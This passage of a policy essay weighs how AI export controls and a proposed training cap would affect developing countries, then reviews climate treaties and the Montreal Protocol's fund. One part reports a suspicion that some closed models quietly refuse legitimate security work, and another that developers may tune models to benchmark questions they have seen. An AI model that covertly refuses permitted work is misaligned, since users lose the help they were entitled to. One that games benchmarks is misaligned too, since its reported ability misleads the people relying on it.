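A country that loses access to American models can turn to open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that country would have to wait for open-weight models to match closed ones. It compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general capability index.

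On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refused to use Chinese models would wait about twice as long for an open-weight model to catch up. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

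Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Moonshot's earlier model was about six months behind the best closed models overall and that its benchmark results overstated its ability. Raschka's method gave 95 days for the same model. A reasonable range for general use is three to ten months.

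Even the upper end of this range is short compared with the time it takes to build a power station or train doctors. Many developers already accept the difference in quality. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, looked at model usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users, but the figures show that developers choose these models when they could have paid for others.

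Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but running them takes expensive hardware. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each. Another common set-up needs at least eight of Nvidia's newest chips, and more for a busy service. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top closed model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

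A Kenyan company needs money but no American licence to buy 64 chips. A Brazilian company may have the money and still have to wait for a licence. An organisation with one ordinary graphics card faces a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year. A university in Dakar could use such a model without a data centre.

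### Why a cap would freeze the gap

American export controls do not stop Moonshot from training its next model and publishing the weights. If open-weight models keep catching up at their recent pace, one will match Claude Fable 5.2 in 2027, and anyone with enough chips will be able to run it.

The controls can still slow this down. Chinese companies rent an estimated 23% of their computing power abroad in 2026, about two-thirds of it in Southeast Asia, according to figures Natixis cites in The Business Times. So roughly 15% of their computing power is in data centres that the November rule affects. If Chinese developers lose much of it, a Nigerian company that uses their models may also have to wait longer, even though the rule does not restrict the company's own purchases.

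An international cap would also apply to Moonshot. Under the 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, both Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could stay in use, but nobody could train a new model large enough to close the 31-point gap between them. Further training within the draft's limits might narrow the gap. Otherwise, the 93-day delay would extend for as long as the cap lasted, unless Anthropic published its model's weights.

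A cap would also stop the leaders from moving further ahead, so a country that cares mostly about its position relative to the United States might prefer a cap to letting the gap grow. But a country that hopes a future model will help it treat malaria loses more from a cap than from an export control, because under a cap nobody develops that model.

| What a country loses | How long the loss might last | What it could use instead | Who loses most |
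|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Until a licence arrives, or indefinitely after a refusal | Chips in American-owned or foreign data centres | Local cloud companies and model developers |
| A model service | 18 days in June 2026, possibly longer next time | Competing services and open-weight models | Companies that built products on the model, and security teams |
| Future models | Five years in Finke's proposal, possibly decades in Scher and colleagues' | Existing models, used better | Anyone whom a more capable model would have helped |

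Losing access to a service causes the most sudden damage, but that damage is the easiest to repair. Losing access to chips does harm more slowly. A long-lasting cap could do far more harm than either, but how much depends entirely on what the missing models could have done.

### Electricity, skills and institutions

Several research groups think that the difficulty of using any AI model holds poorer countries back more than lack of access to the best ones. In *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study for the American think tank New America, Kapur and Rosenberg draw on interviews, surveys and case studies of AI projects in the Global South. They conclude that the gap between what AI can do and what it does in practice matters more than the frontier, and that this gap is widest where money is short, governments have limited capacity and institutions are fragile.

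Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at public finances. Many of these governments already have heavy debts and little room for costly AI programmes, and they often measure the programmes' full effect on the budget badly. He thinks they can still gain by improving governance and making it easier for businesses to use AI. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published his article, has also argued that new infrastructure in Africa takes a long time to pay off and that donors neglect existing infrastructure. Text messages and ordinary phone calls can bring AI to people without smartphones.

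Electricity is another obstacle. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* calls it a hidden constraint and adds that data centres in Brazil compete with farms for water. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* says the necessary upgrades often need more capital and technical skill than a government can mobilise quickly.

A comparison between countries supports this view. Kenya, Nigeria and India can buy American chips without a licence for ordinary purposes, and people there can normally use the same online models as people in Germany. Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal* reports that Microsoft's 2025 survey of AI use found adoption roughly twice as high in the Global North as in the Global South. If legal access were the main obstacle, countries with similar access should use AI about equally. Nearly half the world lacked the basics needed to use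 AI tools. The survey came out before the suspension of June 2026 and the November chip rule, so neither can have caused the gap.

Access may still matter in some places. Interviews and surveys show the obstacles people meet with the models they have, but they are a poor way to find out what people would have done with a model nobody offered them. Better models might also remove some of the other obstacles. A model that needs less expert checking would be most useful in a district with no expert, so a cap could prolong the skills shortage that adoption researchers describe.

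The main constraint also changes as a country develops. Restrictions do the most harm in middle-income countries with their own AI industry, where companies may have electricity, engineers and paying customers and lack only the chips. Export controls are a minor obstacle for most of the least developed countries today, but they could become a serious one if electricity and skills improve faster than access.

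### Slower repairs to software

Security is a separate case because a short delay can do permanent harm. A farmer who gets a better advice service six months late loses six months of benefit, but if a bank finds a flaw in its payment system six months late, criminals may already have emptied its accounts.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, measured a slightly shorter delay of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. One of the institute's tests has 70 tasks, ranging from some that a non-expert could do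 to some that challenge specialists.

The delay may matter less for everyday defence. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini asked eight models to find 15 flaws that developers had repaired in a small web application. They chose repairs published after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have seen the answers. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a narrow margin. The three work for a security company and tested only one program, which was much simpler than a browser or an operating system.

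They also argue that a closed model may not help an ordinary defender at all, because it may refuse security work. Fable at least refuses openly, but they suspect that other models do so without making it clear to the user. A bank in Nairobi that is not part of Project Glasswing has to choose between a filtered closed model and an open one that will do the work. An order that cuts off Fable would do little damage to that bank's security, which suffers more from never having had the unfiltered version.

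Attackers can use open-weight models too. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the changed code before most users receive the update. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each and with only one click from the victim. AISI, as quoted in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026), calls such misuse a "persistent and irreversible" risk.

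The models that protect a developing country from losing access also make it easier to attack. Countries whose offices run old software are especially exposed, because attackers have more time to exploit its flaws. Access to a frontier model would help their defenders find flaws in locally written systems, but updating software faster would protect them more against the attacks Lee describes and would require no foreign licence.

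A cap would not remove this danger. Attackers and defenders could both keep using the open-weight models already in circulation, and the governments and companies that hold stronger closed models would keep their advantage. A state without such models would therefore have reason to ask that its defenders get access to them before it agreed to stop training.

### Delay and catastrophe

Supporters of a cap can reply that developing countries would also suffer from an AI catastrophe. A disaster short of extinction, such as a disease engineered with AI, might harm them more than rich countries because they have fewer hospitals.

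A rough calculation shows how to weigh this danger against the cost of delay. Suppose better AI would raise a poor country's growth from 4% to 5% a year, and a restriction delays the increase. Once the restriction ends, the country grows at 5%, but its income stays below what it would otherwise have been. A three-month delay lowers later income by about 0.2%, because the country misses a quarter of a year's extra growth. If a catastrophe would end all income, a restriction is worth this loss when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would only halve income, the restriction has to lower the probability by twice as much.

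| Length of delay | Later income lost | Reduction in risk needed if a catastrophe ends all income | Reduction needed if it halves income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 years | 4.7% | 4.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 20 years | 17% | 17 points | 35 points |

The result depends on how much the restriction lowers the risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% and a cap would halve it, the reduction is five percentage points, which is just enough to justify a five-year delay but far too little to justify a 20-year one. If the risk is 1%, even a cap that worked perfectly would justify a delay of about one year at most. On these assumptions, the 10% chance that Scher and colleagues consider sufficient for a halt would not justify one lasting 20 years, even if it removed the whole risk.

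But the calculation depends on its growth assumptions and leaves a lot out. If better AI added only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, a 20-year delay would cost about 2% of income, and the case for a cap would be much easier to make. The cost would also be lower if countries could catch up quickly afterwards. The calculation treats extinction as a loss of income, but most people would pay far more than 1% of their income to avoid a 1% chance that they and their children die. Delay can also lead to deaths if a postponed model would have helped to cure a disease.

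*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a formal economic model in which the effect of adding AI capacity also depends on risk. In one numerical example, adding capacity makes people better off if misaligned AI causes no losses that everyone shares, but worse off if it does. In other examples, the economic benefit outweighs the additional risk. Two governments could therefore agree on how AI would affect growth and still disagree about a cap because one takes the shared risk more seriously.

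The danger of catastrophe is a much weaker argument for export controls. The November rule lets American companies keep training larger models at home, so it does little to prevent an accident there. It might reduce misuse abroad or slow Chinese developers, but making a Brazilian cloud company wait a year for chips harms the company without clearly reducing the risk of extinction.

Most of the delay that a cap on AI training would impose on poor countries would occur whether or not they signed it. If the United States and China stopped training frontier models, Chad would not get better models from anyone else. Chad's signature would add almost nothing to safety until improved methods made dangerous training cheap enough to do almost anywhere. The leading countries would then need Chad to enforce a limit against a danger it had done nothing to create, and Chad could reasonably ask for something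 in return.

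## Differentiated responsibility in environmental agreements

In the early 1970s, developing countries first asked for something in return for accepting global limits. Rich countries were beginning to tighten their pollution rules and wanted other governments to protect the environment too. Many developing countries suspected that they would lose exports, aid and factories as a result. They took about twenty years to establish differentiated responsibility as a legal principle, and they have argued ever since about what payments it requires.

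### Founex and Stockholm

The first UN conference on the environment met in Stockholm in June 1972. A year earlier its secretary-general, Maurice Strong, had gathered 27 experts, about half of them from developing countries, at Founex, near Geneva. In a report annexed to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971), they argued that rich countries' environmental problems came from industry, while most of those in poor countries came from poverty, which made people ill through dirty water, bad housing and malnutrition. They saw development as "essentially a cure" for the problems caused by poverty.

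The experts listed what poor countries feared. Rich countries might tax or ban goods made under looser pollution rules, which would shield their own producers. They might divert aid money to slums at home, or delay dams and other projects in poor countries until these met standards written for rich ones. Cleaner machinery might cost 5% to 20% more, though the estimates were vague, and poor countries might have to buy it. The experts admitted that some of this could be no more than "the inherent fears of the weak", but they thought it was up to rich countries to reassure them.

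They also wanted extra money, partly to compensate countries that lost exports and partly to cover the higher cost of development projects. Some proposed a special fund. The panel thought a fund was premature and was willing to use existing institutions if donors clearly marked the money as additional to ordinary aid. It gave no total and did not suggest how much each country should pay. Climate negotiators later struggled with both questions.

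The panel warned most sharply of a future in which importers would judge a product by the pollution its maker had caused, which it called the beginning of "the worst form of protectionism". The European Union now does this through a levy on the carbon released in making imported steel, cement and some other goods. Developing countries complained about the levy at the November 2026 climate talks, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The EU replies that its own producers also pay for their carbon, so the levy only puts importers on the same footing.

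India's prime minister made the case to the whole Stockholm conference, asking, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" (Gandhi, 1972, in *Looking back at Stockholm 1972*). People often quote this question as a statement. The Wire found that the line was missing from an adviser's draft, so she probably added it in the last few days. She also repeated, almost word for word, the UN paper's question of whether awareness of "one earth" would lead to a fairer sharing of environmental costs.

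Indira Gandhi's 1972 speech at the UN made two arguments for treating countries differently. She said that rich countries had gained their head start "through sheer ruthlessness", and that each additional person in them consumed as much as a large number of Asians, Africans or Latin Americans. But she also saw little purpose in apportioning blame, and she based much of her case on the needs of poor people. She said that withholding technology from them would be neither feasible nor acceptable, and that scientists should share their environmental discoveries free of patents. The delegates gave her a standing ovation, according to The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi's speech at the UN* (2022), a reprint of its 1972 report.

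The conference adopted a declaration of 26 principles (United Nations, 1972). Under Principle 11, every state's environmental policies should improve, and not "adversely affect", poorer countries' present and future chances of developing. Under other principles, poor countries should receive extra aid on request and environmental technology on terms that would not burden them. Principle 11 is close to what critics of AI restrictions want today, since it concerns the damage that one country's rules can do to another's economy. It did not, however, give poor countries lighter environmental duties than rich ones.

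### Principle 7 and the American reservation

Negotiators added that idea at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities" in view of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, the developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command". The declaration is not legally binding (Shelton, 2008, *Stockholm Declaration (1972) and Rio Declaration (1992)*), but later treaties took up the principle.

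According to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, the text was a careful compromise that every country except the United States agreed not to reopen. With no support for reopening it, the US government joined the consensus and filed a written statement of its interpretation, which the United Nations (1992) printed in the conference report.

The United States accepted that developed countries had a "special leadership role" because of their industrial development, experience, wealth and skills. But it rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied "any international obligations or liabilities" for itself, including for past pollution, or that reduced the responsibilities of developing countries.

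The statement also addressed Principle 3, under which states must fulfil the right to development in a way that meets the needs of present and future generations. The US government replied that "Development is not a right" but a goal. It accepted technology transfer only on freely negotiated terms that protected patents and other intellectual property, and it declined to adopt a target for foreign aid. A developing country that invokes the right to development against an American export control therefore relies on a right that the United States rejected in 1992, citing "long-standing" policy.

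### Past contribution and present capacity

Differentiated responsibility means that all states share a duty to deal with a common problem, but how much each state must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its resources. A poor state may have a smaller task, a later deadline or a right to receive help, but it is not exempt.

The contribution ground bases a state's duties on the harm it has already caused. It resembles the ordinary rule that whoever causes damage should pay to repair it, and it makes money for poor countries a kind of debt. A rich state that did no harm therefore owes nothing. Under the capacity ground, wealthy states should do more because they are able to, so a state's duties grow as it becomes rich, regardless of who caused the problem.

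Both grounds imply a heavy duty for the United States and a much lighter one for India. Other countries are harder to classify. The table gives rounded Global Carbon Project figures for carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement up to 2023, and World Bank figures for income.

| Country | Share of all emissions to date | Emissions to date per current resident | Annual output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
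| United States | 24% | 1,300 tonnes | $85,000 |
| China | 15% | 190 tonnes | $13,000 |
| India | 3% | 40 tonnes | $2,700 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1% | 500 tonnes | $35,000 |

Saudi Arabia has added little to total past emissions, so it bears little responsibility on the contribution ground if each country counts as one unit. It bears a great deal on the capacity ground because it has far more money per person than most developing countries. It is richer per person than Portugal, which the 1992 climate convention lists among the countries that must pay. Counting past emissions per resident brings the results of the two grounds closer together, because Saudi Arabia's figure is more than twice China's.

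Saudi Arabia is also an awkward case because it sells the fuel that causes the problem. In its written comments at Rio, it objected to measures that would harm developing economies and "lead to discrimination against oil". Chad could object to lost growth in similar words, although it is much less able to bear the loss.

China's duty, by contrast, is heavier when measured for the whole country than when measured per person. Only the United States has emitted more in total, so China's contribution as a country implies a heavy duty. Its income per person is close to the world average and its past emissions per resident are slightly below average, which both suggest a moderate duty. But its government and companies control enormous sums and lead the world in making solar panels and batteries, so the capacity of its whole economy also implies a heavy duty.

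A country's share of responsibility also depends on the year the count starts. Some people object to counting emissions from before about 1990, because few governments understood the harm they were doing until then. If the count starts in 1990, China has emitted more than the United States. Supporters of a longer count reply that rich countries still enjoy the wealth that earlier emissions helped to create, whether or not people knew about the harm at the time.

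### Fixed lists in the 1992 convention

The UN climate convention, which governments also signed at Rio, made the principle part of a binding treaty. Article 3 explicitly includes capacity, asking states to act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

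The negotiators attached lists of countries rather than writing a formula for either ground. One list named the developed countries and the former communist states of Europe, which had to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels. A shorter list named the rich countries that also had to provide money. All other countries counted as developing and mainly had to report on emissions and plan how to limit them. Lists are easy to apply, but a country's classification changes only with its consent, so Saudi Arabia and China are still among the countries eligible to receive money 34 years later.

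Developing countries also obtained Article 4.7, under which the extent to which they carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries meet their own commitments on finance and technology transfer. The article also makes economic development and the end of poverty developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

One can read Article 4.7 as a condition that excuses a poor country if it did not receive the money it was due, or as a prediction that poor countries will manage little without help. The article sets no amount or deadline, and no court decides whether rich countries have done enough, so each side can accuse the other of failing first.

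### Kyoto and the US Senate

In 1995 governments decided that the next climate agreement would add no new commitments for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, therefore set binding targets only for developed and former communist countries, which were to bring their combined emissions about 5% below 1990 levels over the period 2008 to 2012. The United States was assigned a 7% cut, while China, India and Saudi Arabia had no binding targets.

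In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any agreement that bound developed countries unless developing countries took on "new specific scheduled commitments" in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

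The senators had a point about the numbers. China overtook the United States as the largest annual emitter in about 2006, before Kyoto's first target period began. A treaty that left out the fastest-growing large emitter could not have stopped emissions from rising, however well the others complied. China answered that its average citizen still emitted far less than the average American, and that much of its pollution came from making goods for rich countries.

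It is less clear that a Chinese target would have persuaded the United States to join, because the Senate would still have objected to the economic cost. The history of the next agreement strengthens this doubt.

### Paris and pledges for all

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every state must set its own climate pledge and submit a new one every five years, but it faces no penalty for failing to meet its pledge. Differentiation now comes mainly from what states choose to promise. Many developing countries offer a modest target that they will meet by themselves and a stricter one that depends on foreign support, which in effect applies Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC country by country.

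The Paris Agreement says developed countries "should continue taking the lead" with economy-wide emission cuts. A late draft said "shall", but the American delegation insisted on "should" because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent. The text is firmer on finance. Article 9.1 requires developed countries to help fund developing ones, while Article 9.2 only encourages others, such as China and the Gulf states, to contribute.

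The Paris Agreement addressed the Senate's complaint that developing countries had no commitments, but the United States still left. It withdrew under President Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and withdrew again under Trump on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard's environmental law programme, EELP. It also sent no delegation to the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, according to Scientific American.

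Trump is now withdrawing the United States from the 1992 convention as well. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other members, *United States of America* (2026). No other country has ever announced that it would leave. The United States, the largest historical emitter, can leave on a year's notice without penalty, so any developing country that counted on American money under the treaty has no claim to it afterwards.

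### The $100 billion promise

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developed countries set themselves the goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They made the goal dependent on "meaningful mitigation action" by the recipients, so both sides had now set conditions. But they did not divide the sum among themselves, so no single government could be in breach when the total reached only about $83 billion in 2020.

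They first reached the goal in 2022, two years late. The yearly totals come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026):

| Year | Total (US$ billion) | To low-income countries (US$ billion) | Low-income share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 115.9 | 11.1 | 10% |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 8.4 | 6% |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 9.6 | 7% |

These large sums count against the claim that the promise is empty. In 2024, the total exceeded the goal by more than a third. But the poorest countries received less than in 2022, partly because about two-thirds of the money pays for cutting emissions, and they have few emissions to cut.

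The composition of the total is a further problem. Private investment that public money helped to attract rose by $7.6 billion in 2024, while the total rose by only $3.9 billion, so the rest must have fallen by about $3.7 billion. Most of the public money is loans, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. A loan counts in full towards the goal, although the borrower has to repay it. Eurodad, a European network of debt campaign groups, asks how much of this finance reaches the communities that need it most. A loan makes little sense if the payment is a debt for past harm, because the victim pays the money back, but a cheap loan for a profitable solar farm is reasonable if the payment is help from those who can afford it.

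In 2024 governments agreed on a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on "all actors" to raise funding from every source to $1.3 trillion a year, but no particular government is responsible for that amount. To reach $300 billion, the 2024 total would have to grow by about 7% a year. The total grew by 3% in 2024, and at that pace it would be near $190 billion in 2035, although the new goal and its predecessor do not cover exactly the same funding.

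Foreign aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to a report by Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation quoted in news.at's *UNO-Klimakonferenz mit Klimafinanzierung als "Dauerbrenner"*. *Urgent climate finance pleas at COP31 face a non-urgent response* (2026) reports that Britain is turning some climate grants into loans and using the savings to help cap bus fares at home. The Founex experts had worried about this kind of diversion.

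### The Antalya conference of November 2026

COP31, the annual climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, ended without its main political agreement. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it did not clearly mention moving away from fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were more upset about climate finance.

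Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that developing countries wanted a two-year programme on developed countries' duty to pay under Article 9.1 of the Paris Agreement, but got a largely procedural decision. Donors pledged about $50 million to a fund that helps countries adapt to climate change and needs at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. According to Mint's *COP31's failure*, the EU's climate commissioner had called talk of fresh money "dead in the water" before the conference began. The Austrian report cites Bloomberg's view that he was targeting China and the Gulf states, which Europeans want to see among the donors. Here it is the rich countries who argue that responsibility should depend on capacity.

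Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the governments also failed to agree on a baseline for their 2025 promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035. Tripling the 2024 amount of $34.7 billion would give $104 billion a year, while tripling the roughly $20 billion of 2019 would give only about $60 billion. Donors could therefore meet the promise with little more than half of what African governments expected.

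### Technology and the power to do less

Technology transfer has an even weaker record, or at least a less measurable one, because governments never set a numerical goal for it. Private companies own much of the technology, so a government that promises to share it has to buy it from them or force them to license it. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, count seven technology decisions in Antalya. They consider the most significant to be the choice of host for an advisory centre.

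Developing countries got cheap solar panels mostly because Chinese factories mass-produced and exported them. Ordinary trade did more to supply the panels than any promise in the treaties, and it could do so because no exporting government was trying to stop other countries from buying them.

Experience with environmental agreements suggests that a promise of support is worth much more if it names the payers, their shares and a baseline, and if the money arrives before the recipient's duties begin. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone, which later gained a dedicated fund, came closer to this than the climate treaties. Under those treaties, a country that doesn't receive the support it was promised has only one real sanction, which is to do less itself. This gives India some power, because rich countries need it to limit its emissions, but it gives Chad almost none, because abandoning Chad's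 climate plan would have no measurable effect on world temperatures.

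## The Montreal Protocol: more time, money and trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest precedent for a worldwide limit that developing countries accepted. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used the most important of these, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. The first version required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later versions required all countries to stop using CFCs and added other chemicals. Every country has joined.

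### Ten extra years

The original *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Their use could grow up to that level in the meantime. Each country would then make its cuts from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower.

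This limit left room for large increases in CFC use. India had about 850 million people in 1990, so its ceiling was roughly 255,000 tonnes a year. Its factories made less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol*, an Indian account of the treaty's first decade. India and China together could have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the whole world used in 1986. The grace period made the treaty easier for poor countries to accept, but India and China could have cancelled out rich countries' cuts by using their full allowances.

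### Trade with outsiders

The original *Article 4*, also from the Ozone Secretariat, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's taking effect. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-members. They were to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which could have included electronics cleaned with CFCs. Members could not subsidise exports to non-members of equipment for making the chemicals.

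The 1987 text banned only developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members. The Ozone Secretariat's amended text extended this ban to every member from 1993. A small country that made no CFCs then had a strong reason to join. If it stayed out, it would lose its legal supply from members and might be unable to refill its refrigerators, but as a member it could keep buying CFCs for ten years longer than Germany could.

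A non-member could escape the trade bans if it kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data. The bans therefore penalized unrestricted use of the chemicals, and a government that disliked the treaty for other reasons could stay out without facing them.

### India, China and the London bargain

The trade bans did not persuade India or China, which had their own CFC factories and very large home markets. The U.S. Department of State's *Cable State 29359 to Amembassy*, sent when 28 countries had signed the protocol, described the two countries' current CFC use as relatively low but their potential use as substantial. India and China mattered more to the ozone layer than all nine of the developing countries that had signed.

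Their main objection was about money. In the 1987 text, rich countries promised to "facilitate" access to substitutes and to aid, without specifying an amount or who would pay. India and China blamed rich countries for most of the damage, and in 1989 they said they would join only if those countries helped them. The US government resisted a new fund until June 1990, when it relented under pressure from allies, including British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that China then estimated its costs at about $40 million for the first three years, close to the UN's figure. The similar estimates made the amount easier to settle than the principle had been.

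Ministers met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. Dialogue Earth describes a bargain in which developed countries would eliminate CFCs and developing countries would do so ten years later, with help from a fund that developed countries would pay into. China's delegation announced that it would recommend joining the protocol. A day later, after heated negotiations, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, made the same announcement and said that "many of our concerns have now been met", according to a second Los Angeles Times report.

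The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, and donors agreed to add $40 million each for China and India if they joined. They raised it to $200 million in June 1991, when China announced its accession, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in 1992, and the budget reached $240 million.

The London amendment also protected developing countries if the help did not come. Under the amended Article 5, published on the Ozone Secretariat's site, their ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. The climate convention has nearly the same wording, but the ozone treaty also lets a developing country that has done all it can notify the Secretariat that it cannot meet a limit because the support was inadequate. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members have met and decided what to do.

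### Who controls the Multilateral Fund

*Article 10*, from the Ozone Secretariat, sets out the fund's rules. Developed countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN budget mainly by national income. Each government therefore knows its share once the members agree on the total, whereas governments never had set shares of the $100 billion climate goal. The money must be additional to other aid.

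An Executive Committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones approves the fund's spending. If the treaty's members cannot reach consensus on a decision about the fund, it needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group. This prevents donors or recipients from setting rules or funding levels without the other group's support. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study of how the institution developed, calls this equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between North and South. The negotiators tried to limit the precedent by adding a paragraph stating that the arrangement would not prejudge future ones on other environmental issues.

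### What incremental cost means in a refrigerator factory

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before. For example, an imaginary Indian factory in 1995 makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with 1 kg of CFCs in each, mostly in the insulating foam, so it uses 100 tonnes a year. The owner wants to switch to substitutes, one of which is flammable.

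| Item | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|
| New machines, with fire protection | +$1,300,000 |
| Redesign, testing and staff training | +$200,000 |
| A worn-out machine that the owner would have replaced anyway | −$200,000 |
| Two years of dearer materials, at $1 per refrigerator | +$200,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,500,000 |

The grant is $15 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use that the factory ends. If the new materials were $1 cheaper than the old ones, the last cost would become a saving and the total would fall to $1.1 million. The fund would pay nothing towards a second production line to double output.

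The word "agreed" gives the Committee considerable power. The Committee can dispute whether the old machine was worn out, and it caps what it pays per kilogram, so the factory might receive less than its full costs.

This definition also leaves out growth that never happens and costs to customers. It is meant to put the factory back where it would have been without the treaty. Development Alternatives expected Indian households to throw away working refrigerators because they could no longer get them refilled. Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, reported that Indian producers also faced a possible ban on exporting the chemicals to other developing countries.

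### What the fund has paid for

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects, worth about $4.5 billion, in 144 developing countries. It says these projects have ended 510,094 tonnes of yearly production and consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. This figure adds production to consumption, so it may count a tonne twice if one country both made and used it. By the Ozone Secretariat's broader measure, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances.

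India had expected far more money than it received in the early years. Sharma put the expected total at $2 billion and the amount received by mid-1995 at just over $10 million. Two years later, Development Alternatives put the estimated cost at $1.6 billion and the grants approved at $24 million. Some donors were also slow to pay. A speaker at the members' 1992 meeting complained of "the failure of a great many countries to pay", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*.

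The Indian estimates look much too high in hindsight. A sum of $2 billion would be 44% of everything the fund has approved for 144 countries in 35 years, and India gave up CFCs without receiving that much. But Indian firms and households may have paid some of the difference themselves, and the fund's totals do not show how much.

Because the fund pays for chemicals avoided, most of its money goes to countries that used a lot of them. Countries that use small quantities have received about $350 million, under 9% of the amount that the fund divides between large and small users. Chad, for example, could get help training technicians and customs officers, but it had few factories to convert. This division is reasonable as compensation for the cost of complying, though it would be a poor way to distribute development aid.

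The fund's finances are now weaker. In November 2026, members meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The $360 million is the smallest new contribution since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. The treaty's experts had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda*), so the package covers 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

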